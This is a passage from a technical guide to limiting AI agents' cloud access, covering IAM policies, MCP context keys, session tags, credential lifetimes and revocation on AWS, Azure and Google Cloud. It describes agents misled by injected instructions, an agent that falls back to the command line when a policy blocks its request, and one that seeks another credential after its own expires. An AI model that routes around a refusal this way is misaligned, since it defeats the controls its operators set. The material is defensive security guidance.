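| Pass a function a role that can delete disks | SCP | 1 (disk 23) |
| Pass a function an administrator's role | None, because the function can edit labels | 32 |

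None of these extra permissions has "delete" in its name, so a reviewer who searches the agent's policies for that word would miss them. A company that must allow iam:PassRole can at least specify which roles the agent may pass.

### AWS's three principles for agents

In 2026, AWS published three principles for agents that reach its services through MCP servers. It tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, to control which roles agents run under, and to treat agents' requests differently from people's.

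On the assumption that an agent could use any permission it has, AWS wants administrators to ask how much damage would follow if it acted outside its purpose, rather than what it needs, as they would ask of ordinary software. AWS warns of tampered tools as well as mistakes and injected instructions. If someone has altered a component that an MCP server depends on, the server can use the agent's credentials to copy data out of the account, even if the model makes no mistake and reads no injected instructions.

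AWS suggests checking whether read-only access would be enough. It would be for most of the disk task's 20 minutes, which the agent spends finding unused disks. The launching program could give the agent a read-only session for the search, then a second session with permission to delete the test disks once it has a list. If the agent read an injected instruction while searching, it would not yet be able to delete anything. The instruction could still influence the list, so the second session also needs the limit of 8 disks.

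A company's control over an agent's roles depends on who wrote the agent. If the company wrote it, the agent's program can request a new session with a session policy for each tool. A developer who uses a ready-made agent such as Claude Code can't change how it requests credentials, and can only choose its role in a settings file. AWS advises companies to create narrow roles for agents and direct developers to them, but admits that this step depends on the developers' cooperation.

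Permissions boundaries and service control policies (SCPs) do not depend on it. But if a developer ignores the advice and lets the agent use her own role, a boundary strict enough for the agent will also restrict her.

Permissions also tend to grow after a company sets them. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against adding a permission whenever an agent reports a refused request, without checking whether the request fits the agent's purpose. A refusal may be the only sign that an agent has misunderstood its task. The same guidance criticizes companies that review agents' permissions once a year, as they do for employees. AWS's three principles call for quarterly reviews and suggest labeling every role meant for agents, so that the security team can find the ones without a boundary.

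### Marking an agent's requests

When Dana and an agent both use her role, AWS can treat their requests differently only if it can distinguish them. It offers two ways to mark the requests.

The MCP servers that AWS runs add two fields, called context keys, to every request they forward. aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true for any request that came through such a server, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP holds the server's name. A policy can deny deletion when the first field is true, which leaves Dana free to delete disks by hand. AWS also shows an SCP that uses the same field to block every request through its MCP servers across an organization, for companies that do not want agents in their accounts.

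A company that runs its own MCP server can instead use session tags, which are labels that a program attaches to a session when it takes on a role. The tags stay with the session until it ends. For example, a policy can deny deletion to any session whose AccessType tag has the value "AI". A session tag has an effect only if a policy refers to it, whereas a session policy restricts the session directly. The company can request both in the same call.

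How far an administrator can rely on a condition depends on who sets the value it checks. AWS sets the two context keys itself, so the caller can't forge them. The customer's own server sets the session tags, and anyone with the right permission can change a disk's labels. The least reliable field is aws:referer, which holds the web page a browser reports having followed a link from. The caller can put anything there, and AWS warns customers not to use it to keep unauthorized people out.

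AWS warns that requests from the ordinary command-line tool are not marked as coming through an MCP server, so a policy that denies deletion through MCP servers has no effect on them. Even an agent with no malicious intent may try the command line after the MCP server refuses its request, because the command line is another way to finish the task.

AWS says the agent's underlying role must have narrow permissions, since a role without permission to delete disks can't delete them by either route. AWS also suggests removing the agent's command-line access, which is practical for an agent that only manages cloud resources but hardly practical for one that writes and tests code.

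A policy can also require the mark. If the agent has its own role, that role can allow deletion only when the request came through AWS's MCP server. AWS then refuses delete requests from the command line, because they have no mark. The agent can still delete just as much through the server, but it has to use the route the company monitors. This doesn't work when the agent uses Dana's role, because it would block her own delete commands too.

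Another remedy is to mark the credentials instead of the route. If the launching program gives the agent a session that is already tagged, every request made with those credentials carries the tag, including requests from the command line. Steele's method for laptops also attaches the information to the credentials. Both methods work only if the agent cannot access Dana's unmarked credentials.

A policy can also block people by accident when their requests lack a field it checks. One of AWS's examples includes a statement that, judging by its name, is meant to ban managing AWS's container service through the wrong MCP server. It denies every request without the right server name, so it would also deny requests that people send directly, which have no server name. A similar example in the three principles avoids this by denying only requests that came through an AWS MCP server. A company should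 therefore test a new policy with a person's request as well as an agent's.

### Passing a user's limits to other services

Such marks show that an agent sent a request, but not whom it was working for. If the agent serves both Dana and the intern, AWS must identify which of them asked before it can apply that person's limits.

AWS says it is a common mistake to let the agent take on the user's role. It recommends that the agent keep its own role and carry the user's identity as signed claims in a token, like the one that names both Dana and the disk agent.

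For AWS resources, session tags can do this work. Suppose every disk has a label that names the team it belongs to. When Dana starts the agent, the launching program verifies her sign-in token, reads her team from it, and attaches the team's name to the session as a tag. The role's policy allows deletion only if the two match:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "aws:ResourceTag/team": "${aws:PrincipalTag/team}",
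    "aws:ResourceTag/env": "test"
  }
}
```

If the test disks belong to Dana's team and the intern is on another team, the agent can delete 8 disks when it works for Dana and none when it works for the intern, and the administrator doesn't have to write a separate policy for each person. The launching program must set the tag, because if the agent could choose its own, an injected instruction could make it claim to work for any team.

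Services outside AWS apply their own access rules. Help Net Security reports that in the demonstration with sales and finance staff, Salesforce returned only the records that its sharing rules let each employee see. According to ITmedia, with AWS's credential broker the outside service also enforces the user's permissions and records the access under the user's name.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure and Google Cloud can impose most of the same limits, but they divide them up differently.

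| Limit | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an identity may do | Policies on a role | Role assignment for a subscription, resource group or single resource | Allow policy on a folder, project or single resource |
| Cap on one identity | Permissions boundary | No general equivalent, though a condition can limit which roles an identity may assign to others | Principal access boundary, which limits the resources but not the operations |
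| Narrower permissions for one session | Session policy | No direct equivalent | Credential Access Boundary, for Cloud Storage only |
| Ban on deletion above the level of one identity | SCP | Azure Policy with the "denyAction" effect, or a resource lock | Deny policy |
| Separate container for production | Account | Subscription | Project |

In Azure and Google Cloud, permissions granted at one level also apply at every level below it, and they add to any permissions granted there. An agent with permission to delete disks in a whole Azure subscription can delete them in every resource group in that subscription, and assigning it a narrower role for one group doesn't remove that permission. It is therefore safest to grant an agent few permissions and to grant them at a low level, such as a single resource group.

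For the disk task in Azure, the company would put the 8 test disks in a separate resource group and give the agent a role for that group only. Conditions on Azure role assignments mostly apply to stored data and the assignment of roles, so the label-based policy from the AWS example wouldn't work for disks. This is arguably an advantage, since an agent that can edit labels couldn't widen its access by doing so.

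Azure's resource locks stop everyone, including the subscription's owner, from deleting a resource until somebody removes the lock. The owner can remove it, so an agent with the owner's role can remove the lock and then delete the resource. Like the "env" label, a lock protects against an agent only if the agent can't change it.

The lack of session policies matters most to companies that want to use one identity for many tasks. On AWS, the program that launches the agent can narrow a broad role for the next 20 minutes. For disks on Azure or Google Cloud, someone has to create a narrow identity or grant before the task and remove it afterwards.

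### Separate accounts for test and production

All the limits so far require somebody to identify the right disks by label, group or name. A company can avoid most of this work by moving the 32 production disks to a different AWS account. An agent with a role in the test account then can't delete them, even if it has an administrator role there.

Access across accounts requires permission from both accounts. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* demonstrates this with a software provider whose customers use its agent from their own accounts. AWS refuses a request unless the provider's policy allows the customer's role and the customer's policy allows that role to call the agent. In the same example, a health care company can reach the agent only from its own private network, because an explicit denial blocks requests from anywhere else.

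To delete a production disk, an agent in the test account would need to take on a role in the production account, and only someone with authority in the production account can allow this. None of the workarounds described earlier avoids this requirement, because relabeling disks, changing policies, and passing an administrator's role to a function in the test account affect only that account.

Separate accounts also make the organization's denial more reliable. The security team can attach an SCP to the production account that denies disk deletion to everyone except one named role. This SCP doesn't refer to labels, so disk 23 is as safe as the others.

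However, separate accounts don't protect one of the 8 test disks from an agent that is allowed to change another, and they don't protect production from an agent that works there. A company that sets up a role for agents in the production account needs all the finer limits there too.

It also takes some effort, which is why Grigorev, who runs his platform alone, decided against it after losing his database. The extra work is easier to justify for a company with several engineers. Some of that work is also becoming simpler. 林 reports that the preview of IAM for Agents lets a company manage its agents' identities centrally for all its accounts.

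The separation fails if the agent can read credentials for both accounts, which could easily happen on an engineer's laptop. If Dana signs the agent in to AWS's MCP server through OAuth, it can't switch accounts within a session, because AWS doesn't support this. If she instead uses the program that signs requests with the credentials on her laptop, she can configure that program for several accounts at once. For the disk task, she should configure it with only the test account's credentials.

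## How long should an agent's access last?

Even a session that covers only the 8 test disks should end once the agent has deleted them. But the agent, its credential, its ability to get another credential, and the work it has started in the cloud can all stop at different times.

### Four clocks

- The agent run lasts from the moment Dana starts the agent until its program stops.
- The temporary credential works until its expiry time, which the provider sets when it issues the credential.
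- The right to renew lets a program obtain another credential when the old one expires. It can be a refresh token or permission to take on a role again.
- Work in the cloud continues on the provider's machines once a request has started it. If the agent asks AWS to back up a disk, AWS accepts the request at once and then copies the data itself.

Suppose Dana starts the agent with a credential that lasts one hour. She can renew it for 8 hours because she has signed in to the company's systems. At minute 18, the agent requests a backup that takes 15 minutes. Dana closes the agent at minute 20, when it finishes its task.

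| Clock | When it stops |
|---|---|
| Agent run | Minute 20 |
| Backup in the cloud | Minute 33 |
| Temporary credential | Minute 60 |
| Right to renew | 8 hours |

After Dana closes the agent, anyone with a copy of the credential can use it for another 40 minutes, and a program on her laptop can get new credentials for more than 7 hours.

The agent's session, its credential, its right to renew that credential and the work it started can end in different orders. If the credential expires while the agent is working, the agent keeps running but its requests fail, and it may look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. If an administrator withdraws the right to renew 30 minutes into a 60-minute credential, the credential still works for the remaining 30 minutes. A backup that the agent started normally finishes even if the credential expires first, because AWS checked the permission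 when it accepted the request. A function that the agent created can run for months, because it has its own role and AWS renews the credentials automatically.

AC-12 requires a company to end a session's processes along with the session, so in practice the company has to set all four time limits.

### How long the providers' credentials last

| Credential | Default lifetime | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|
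| AWS role | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| AWS role taken on from another role | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| AWS session started with a user's permanent key | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Azure access token | 60 to 90 minutes | 28 hours |
| Google Cloud service-account token | 1 hour | 12 hours |

A program that takes on an AWS role can request a session lasting from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum (AWS, *AssumeRole*), which is one hour unless an administrator raises it (AWS, *maxSessionDuration*). The longer sessions in the third row are for people or programs that already have a permanent key. They cannot use these sessions to change IAM settings unless they have also confirmed their login with a second factor.

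AWS's *Methods to assume a role* explains that when a program uses one role's credentials to take on another role, which AWS calls role chaining, the new credentials last at most one hour. If the program asks for longer, the request fails. Agents hosted in the cloud often run into this limit because they already have a role when they take on a narrower one for a task.

A role's maximum session length does not apply to sessions that AWS services start, including those that supply credentials to programs on AWS servers. AWS replaces those credentials automatically, so an agent on such a server has access for as long as the server runs with that role, even if the administrator has set the maximum to one hour.

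Azure picks each access token's lifetime at random, with an average of 75 minutes. It may extend the lifetime to between 24 and 28 hours if the program and the service it calls both support continuous access evaluation, which tells the service almost immediately about events such as a disabled account. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* explains that customers can instead choose a lifetime between 10 minutes and one day. *Using configurable token lifetimes in Microsoft Entra ID, .NET and Microsoft Graph* (damienbod, 2026) notes that this option had become generally available by May 2026. Administrators have to set it with code or commands because the admin center has no screen for it.

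Customers cannot choose the lifetime for managed identities, which Azure creates for programs that run on its machines and whose secrets it manages. These identities are otherwise a good choice for agents because nobody has to store a key. Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, said that Azure caches data about managed identities for around 24 hours, so a change to an identity's groups or roles can take several hours to take effect.

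On Google Cloud, a service account's token lasts an hour by default. A program can request up to 12 hours if the company has exempted the account in its organization policy, according to Google Cloud's *Method*. Google Cloud's *Token types* notes that nobody can revoke these tokens early, so the choice of lifetime deserves some care.

Besides these limits on credentials, services that host agents also limit how long an agent can run. When AWS released AgentCore in October 2025, the service by default stopped a run after 15 minutes of inactivity or 8 hours in total, and customers could change both settings. If the agent's program took on another role 15 minutes before the 8-hour limit and received a one-hour credential, a copy of that credential could still work for 45 minutes after the run ended.

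### NIST's one-hour recommendation

In IR 8587, its guidance on protecting tokens, NIST also recommends that access and identity tokens be valid for no more than an hour and requires services to reject expired ones, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. NIST (2026) published the final version on September 15, 2026. The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding.

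Nearly all Azure tokens with a default lifetime last longer than the one hour NIST recommends. A company can set a shorter lifetime for most of its applications, but not for an agent with a managed identity.

NIST's draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), does not set a stricter rule because systems differ in their other protections, which makes a single threshold hard to set. It lets providers and customers adjust a token's lifetime if, for example, they can detect and revoke a stolen token, or if the token works only with a key that the thief doesn't have. By that reasoning, a 28-hour Azure token could be acceptable where services receive notice of a disabled account almost immediately, though the notice would help only after somebody had discovered the theft. The draft also recommends shorter lifetimes for riskier resources.

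Mascellino reports that IR 8587 applies to agents when they use signed tokens but does not cover the wider risks of giving agents access, for which NIST is still developing guidelines. IR 8587 mainly covers tokens that the issuer signs with a private key and others check with a public one, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). AWS role credentials probably fall outside that scope because they contain a secret that the agent's program uses to sign each request, but the reasons for a short lifetime apply to them just as much.

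### What a short lifetime prevents

Suppose a thief copies a credential at a random moment during its lifetime *L*. On average, half of that lifetime has passed, so the expected time left is

*L* − *L*/2 = *L*/2

A stolen 12-hour credential has 6 hours left on average, and a stolen 15-minute credential has 7.5 minutes. The next table shows what a thief with permission to read and delete all 40 disks could do in that time, at the earlier rates of 2 copies an hour or 5 deletions a second.

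| Lifetime | Average time left | Disks copied | Disks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 0 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 | 40 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 | 40 |
| 36 hours | 18 hours | 36 | 40 |

These averages don't apply to a thief who has installed a program on Dana's laptop, because that thief can steal each new credential as it is issued and use it for its full lifetime.

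Shortening a credential's lifetime does almost nothing to prevent a deletion that takes 8 seconds. A 15-minute credential stolen at a random moment in its lifetime has at least 8 seconds left in 99% of cases, and when the agent itself deletes something by mistake, it always has a working credential.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest considering single-use tokens for high-risk applications. If each token allowed one deletion, the agent would need 8 tokens for its task, and a thief who copied one could delete one disk. This limits the number of actions instead of the time, but the disk service would have to record which tokens it had already accepted.

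### When the thief can renew

The *L*/2 calculation assumes that the thief has only the credential. If the thief also has the right to renew, and that right lasts for another period *R*, the thief can obtain a last credential just before *R* ends and use it until it expires. The total access is then up to

*R* + *L*

If *R* is 30 days, a thief has access for up to 30 days and 12 hours with 12-hour credentials, and up to 30 days and 15 minutes with 15-minute ones, a reduction of less than 2%. This applied to the thieves in the Drift case because they had refresh tokens.

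Permission to renew access often has no fixed end date. A Microsoft refresh token expires after 90 days without use, but otherwise it works until someone revokes it, and customers have not been able to change these rules since January 2021. A thief who uses the token every few weeks can therefore keep it working for years. A company can use a separate setting to make people sign in more often, but when an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to sign in.

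On AWS, a company can accidentally let a role's sessions be renewed indefinitely. Each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. If the list includes the role itself, a session of that role can start another session of the same role. Companies sometimes need this, for example when a program has to add a session policy to the role it already has. But a thief who copied one credential could use it to request a new one every hour and so keep access. The one-hour limit on role chaining doesn't prevent this because it applies to each credential separately. A company should leave the disk agent's role out of that role's own trust policy.

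For people, the draft of IR 8587 ties the lifetime of a refresh token to how soon they must sign in again. Software has no such deadline, so Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra protection for its refresh tokens, including checks for signs of theft and a register of the devices that may use them. Where possible, the token should also be unusable without a private key. They say high-assurance systems may omit refresh tokens and require a new login when the access token expires.

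Separating the right to renew from the credential still helps, because the issuer can refuse each renewal. With 15-minute tokens, access ends within 15 minutes of a company telling the issuer to stop renewing, even if the services that accept the tokens never check for revocation. The agent should receive only the short-lived token, as it does from AWS's credential broker. A thief who copies that token then gets *L*/2 of access on average and cannot renew it.

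A thief who steals the issuer's signing key can create new tokens with any expiry date, and so doesn't need to renew old ones. Attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The final IR 8587 therefore also limits how long an issuer uses a key. It recommends at most 90 days for high-impact systems and less than a year for others, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

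### What short sessions cost

A credential that expires in the middle of a task can leave the work half done. If the disk agent's 15-minute credential expires while the agent is still looking for unused disks, it deletes nothing, and Dana can start again. But if an agent is moving a database to a new server and its credential expires after it has switched off the old server, customers have no database until someone notices. Before the agent starts a step that it can't safely leave unfinished, its program should check how much time the credential has left.

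The same problem has occurred with ordinary automated jobs. GitLab's job-running software requested AWS credentials that would last as long as the job's time limit. Jobs with a limit of more than an hour failed to upload their files, because the software was chaining roles and AWS limits chained sessions to one hour. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* fixed this by capping the requested duration at an hour.

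Spacelift runs infrastructure changes for companies, and some customers' jobs failed because their credentials expired after 60 minutes. Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* recommends that the machine doing the work take on the role directly, rather than through another role, so that the credential can last up to 12 hours. This prevents those failures, but a stolen 12-hour credential would remain valid for 6 hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for a 60-minute one.

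Renewing credentials also creates traffic. An agent that works around the clock needs 2 credentials a day if each lasts 12 hours, 24 if each lasts one hour, and 96 if each lasts 15 minutes. A thousand agents with 15-minute credentials would send only about one renewal request a second, but the requests can bunch together if many agents start at the same time. Microsoft varies its tokens' lifetimes to avoid hourly spikes, according to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*. Programs on Azure machines generally get their tokens from a local service that accepts five requests a second and rejects the rest, according to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*. If 100 agents on one machine restarted together, the last would wait about 20 seconds for a token.

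Outages of the sign-in system are a more serious problem with short-lived credentials. A 30-minute outage would cut off every agent with a 15-minute credential, but only about 4% of agents with 12-hour credentials issued at random times.

The most dangerous drawback of short sessions is that people avoid them altogether. Fisher and Galluzzo observe in their NIST post that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial version working. One commenter adds that people do this to have the agent running "on a Friday afternoon". A permanent key never expires, so a copy from a two-year-old backup still works.

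A one-hour limit on a four-hour job can therefore make a company less secure if an engineer responds by storing a permanent key. The company should make renewing access easier than storing a key. AWS already makes renewal easy for programs on its servers. On Google Cloud, the command-line tool can obtain short-lived tokens by itself, according to Google Cloud's *Short-lived service account credentials*. A program that requests its own tokens must also request replacements, because Google Cloud does not refresh them automatically.

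### Limits on idle time, total time and the task

An AWS role credential has only a total time limit. It expires at the set time, regardless of whether it is in use or the task is finished. To end access after a period of inactivity or when the task is complete, a company needs a program that monitors the agent, stops it and refuses to renew its credential. The right combination of these limits depends on who is present and how predictable the work is. The settings below are examples for three kinds of agent.

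| Agent | Credential | Right to renew | Agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, working with Dana | 1 hour | While she is signed in, for up to 8 hours | Stops 30 minutes after her last message |
| Scheduled, checking disks every night | 40 minutes | None | Stops when the check is complete, or after 40 minutes |
| Day-long, copying the 32 production disks | 1 hour | Until all the disks are copied, for up to 24 hours | Stops when the right to renew ends |

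An idle limit suits the interactive agent if it counts from Dana's last message rather than the agent's last request, because a stuck agent can keep sending requests. A 30-minute limit leaves enough time for the 20-minute disk task. If a task takes longer than the limit, Dana has to come back and confirm that she still wants it.

The nightly agent does the same work each time and usually takes 20 minutes. A total limit of 40 minutes, twice the usual time, leaves room for a slow night. The agent doesn't need to renew its credential, because the scheduler requests a new one for each run. An idle limit would add little, because if the agent crashes at minute 20, its credential expires 20 minutes later anyway.

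Copying 32 disks one at a time, at half an hour each, takes 16 hours. That is longer than any AWS role credential lasts, so the day-long agent needs its credential renewed. Before each renewal, the launching program should check which disks still need copying instead of asking the agent. The 24-hour limit covers the case where one copy never finishes.

This agent spends nearly all its time waiting for AWS to copy data. AgentCore's default idle limit could stop it during the first copy, and the default limit of 8 hours would stop it halfway through the disks. The company could raise both limits as far as the service allows, or it could start a new run each time a copy finishes, with a 15-minute credential that lasts just long enough to check the result and request the next copy. No run would then need permission to renew its credential, and the agent would have a working credential for only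 8 of the 16 hours.

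## How is a running agent cut off, and what survives?

Suppose at minute 12, Dana sees the disk agent delete a disk that a colleague still needs. The agent's credential works for another 48 minutes, which is too long to wait. She can close the agent's program, delete the key the program used to sign in, or end its session with the cloud, but each of these leaves something running.

Closing the program stops the agent from choosing further actions but does not invalidate copies of its credential. Google Cloud warns that someone who copies tokens from a machine can keep using them elsewhere after losing access to the machine.

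Deleting the key prevents new sessions but does not end existing ones, and the key itself may keep working for a while after it is deleted. Leon (2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*) deleted ten Google API keys, one per trial, and sent 3 to 5 requests a second with each until none succeeded. The keys, which give access to services such as Gemini and Maps, worked for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Google first declined to fix this, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug.

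A minute after the keys were deleted, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Even at 5%, a program sending 5 requests a second would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through in ten seconds, if each request succeeds or fails independently. Agents often retry failed requests, so they may still be able to use a partly deleted key.

Ending the session makes the credential useless everywhere, including on a thief's machine. But the agent's program keeps running and may look for another credential, so Dana needs to do all three.

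### Ending a session on AWS

According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, temporary credentials "cannot be revoked" once AWS has issued them. However, AWS checks permissions at every request, so an administrator can remove all of a credential's permissions. The credential then still identifies the principal, but AWS denies every request made with it.

The IAM console has a button for this, labeled "Revoke active sessions". As AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains, the button adds a policy to the role that denies every request from sessions that began before a given time. If an administrator presses it at 14:03:00, the policy contains roughly this statement:

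```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T14:03:30Z" }
  }
}
```

The policy's cutoff time is about 30 seconds in the future because the policy takes time to reach all of AWS's regions, and the agent could start a new session in the meantime. AWS refuses a credential issued at 13:51 or 14:03:20, but one issued at 14:04 works normally.

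An agent that can take on the role again therefore regains its access within a minute. If the agent runs on an AWS server, AWS replaces its credentials automatically. The administrator must also stop new sessions, either by removing the launching program from the role's trust policy or by denying everything to the role with no time condition. If only the agent uses the role, the unconditional denial is simpler because it covers both old and new sessions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a policy change can take a few minutes to take effect.

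Both measures also cut off any other programs that share the role. AWS can instead deny a single session by its name or its source identity. If the agent uses one role to take on another, the session name can change but the source identity stays the same. A denial attached to the first role doesn't apply to a session of the second, so the source identity is useful for identifying the agent there.

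The launching program could set the source identity to something like "dana.disk-run-17". An administrator could then use an SCP to deny that one run, or every run on Dana's behalf with the pattern "dana.*".

Some kinds of access need separate treatment:

- Requests signed with a permanent key have no issue time, so the time condition doesn't match them. Someone has to disable the key.
- If the administrator only removes permissions from the role, a resource's own policy may still let the agent in. An explicit denial prevents this.
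- Nobody can revoke the sessions of a service-linked role, which an AWS service uses for its own work, or change the permissions of the root user.
- IAM can't edit the roles that IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees, creates for them.

Disabling an employee's account in the company's own directory doesn't end AWS sessions that are already open. AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* explains that role sessions run independently of the sign-in session once they have started.

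For these roles, AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing an SCP in advance that denies everything to an unspecified user. In an incident, AWS has the administrator add the user's ID to the SCP before removing the user's role assignments. Removing the assignments first would leave the open session working until the SCP changed.

### OAuth tokens

How quickly a company can cut off an OAuth token depends on how the receiving service validates it. Some tokens are only a reference, so the service has to check with the issuing server at each use to find out what the token allows. The issuer can then end access at the next request, but each request to the service requires a second request to the issuer. Other tokens are self-contained, and the service checks the signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token without contacting the issuer.

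*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published as RFC 7009, defines the standard way to revoke access and refresh tokens. A program sends the token to the server that issued it, which invalidates it immediately, although the change may take a while to reach other servers. The standard requires servers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Revoking a refresh token stops renewal, but a self-contained access token continues to work until it expires.

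RFC 7009 is also awkward to use in an emergency. The issuer accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token, so a security team needs that program's identity, any secret it signs in with, and the token itself. The issuer also reports success when the token is invalid, so the team can't tell from the response whether it mistyped the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard for users who log out or uninstall an app, and they state that it is not generally meant as a defense against theft.

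Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a request better suited to incidents, in which a security tool asks the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. The proposal is a draft, not yet a standard.

### Continuous access evaluation at Microsoft

Microsoft's sign-in system, Entra, supports neither the standard method for revoking tokens (RFC 7009) nor the one for checking them online, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) by the German security company ERNW. After an administrator disables a user and revokes their refresh tokens, an access token already issued can still work for up to 90 minutes.

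Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation (CAE). When an administrator disables a user, resets a password or revokes a user's refresh tokens, Entra notifies participating services, which then reject the user's unexpired tokens. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but says it can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to take effect.

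In ERNW's tests, most revocations took 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, but often took up to 5 minutes at Exchange. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event. To measure coverage, ERNW also requested tokens for Microsoft's own services. It could inspect the tokens for 740 services, and only 33 of those services had tokens marked as supporting CAE.

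The 33 did not include Azure Resource Manager, which receives requests to create and delete Azure disks, or Azure's storage service and its store for secrets. An agent that deletes disks in Azure can therefore keep using its token until the token expires, however quickly Entra detects the problem.

Coverage of software identities is narrower still. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, from applications that a company has built for its own use, and excludes managed identities. Disabling or deleting the identity triggers revocation, as does a finding that it is at high risk. An administrator can cause such a finding by marking the identity as compromised, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes.

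The program that requests a token decides whether CAE applies to it. ERNW points out that someone who steals a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can request an ordinary access token, which CAE events can't revoke.

For the disk task on Azure, the company has to remove the agent's role assignment, and with a managed identity this may not take effect for hours. A resource lock that the agent can't remove also helps in the meantime, though it doesn't prevent copying.

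### Telling other services that a session is over

If Dana's agent uses services from several companies, each company needs to know when the agent's session has ended. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved standards for this in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework specifies how one system delivers security messages to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), on which Microsoft based CAE, defines messages about sessions.

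One of these messages is "session revoked", specified in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). It identifies the session and can include when and why it was revoked, and whether an administrator, a user, a policy or a system caused the revocation. The sender can also describe the session by its properties. If the sender names Dana and her laptop, the message applies to every session that matches both, which would include those of agents running there under her identity.

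CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to an agent with its own identity. It defines the message but doesn't specify how fast the recipient must act. The time of the revocation and the time of the message are separate fields, and in one of the specification's examples they are 168 seconds apart. That gap is only illustrative, but any estimate of how long the agent keeps its access should also include the sender's delay.

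The message has no effect at a service that doesn't listen for it. ERNW found no public way for other companies to connect their services to Microsoft's CAE. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out the minimum features that products need to exchange such messages, but it doesn't require support for every use case, so a company buying a product for this purpose should ask whether it supports "session revoked".

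### Disabling a Google Cloud service account

If an agent on Google Cloud is using a person's credentials, an administrator who has the token can send it to Google's revocation endpoint, which invalidates both the access token and the refresh token behind it. Google Cloud has no such method for the tokens of service accounts, the identities that software uses.

Disabling the service account also cuts off a running agent, because Google Cloud then rejects the account's existing tokens and refuses to issue new ones. The documentation describes the effect as immediate, although a code sample in Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service accounts* waits 5 seconds before checking it. Every other program that uses the account also loses access.

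However, the old tokens work again if an administrator re-enables the account before they expire. Google Cloud therefore advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling it, or longer if the company allows longer-lived tokens. With 12-hour tokens, re-enabling the account the same afternoon may let the thief back in.

A deny policy is less drastic because it can block only the dangerous operations and leave the account working, but it is slower. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of 2 minutes for policy changes and says it can be 7 minutes or more. Removing the account from a group that has the permissions can take hours.

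| Method | Documented delay | Does it stop the disk agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS denial on the role | About 30 seconds, sometimes a few minutes | Yes, if the agent can't start a new session |
| OAuth revocation, token checked at each use | Immediate, apart from delays between servers | Yes |
| OAuth revocation, self-contained token | The rest of the token's life | Only when the token expires |
| Microsoft CAE | Up to 15 minutes | No, because Azure Resource Manager doesn't support it |
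| CAEP "session revoked" message | None specified | Only if the disk service acts on it |
| Disabling a Google Cloud service account | Immediate | Yes, until someone enables the account again |
| Google Cloud deny policy | Usually 2 minutes, sometimes 7 or more | Yes |

### How long the harm can continue

The provider's delay is only part of the time an agent has. Somebody must first notice the fault and then decide to act. Let *v* be the time for which the credential remains valid when the fault begins, *d* the time to detect the fault, *c* the time to decide what to do, and *p* the time until the revocation takes effect everywhere. The agent or thief can then do harm for

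min(*v*, *d* + *c* + *p*)

This is the *t* in the earlier formula for the number of disks lost. Suppose one company has an alarm and a prepared script, so detection takes 1 minute, the decision 1 minute and propagation 2 minutes. At another company, someone notices after 45 minutes, spends 30 minutes finding a person who is allowed to act, and waits 5 minutes for the policy to spread. The table shows the result for each company if a thief copies 2 disks an hour.

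| Response | Credential's remaining life | Harm continues for | Disks copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 0 complete |
| Fast | 6 hours | 4 minutes | 0 complete |
| Slow | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 |
| Slow | 6 hours | 80 minutes | 2 |

With the slow response, the short credential expires before anyone makes a decision. Short lifetimes therefore matter most to companies that respond slowly. But if the thief can renew the credential, *v* includes the whole renewal period, and the value in the third row also becomes 80 minutes.

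Halving the provider's propagation time would save the slow company 2.5 minutes, while halving the time taken to notice the fault would save 22.5 minutes. In the Drift theft, 12 days passed between the first known export and the revocation of the tokens, so a few minutes of propagation would hardly have mattered.

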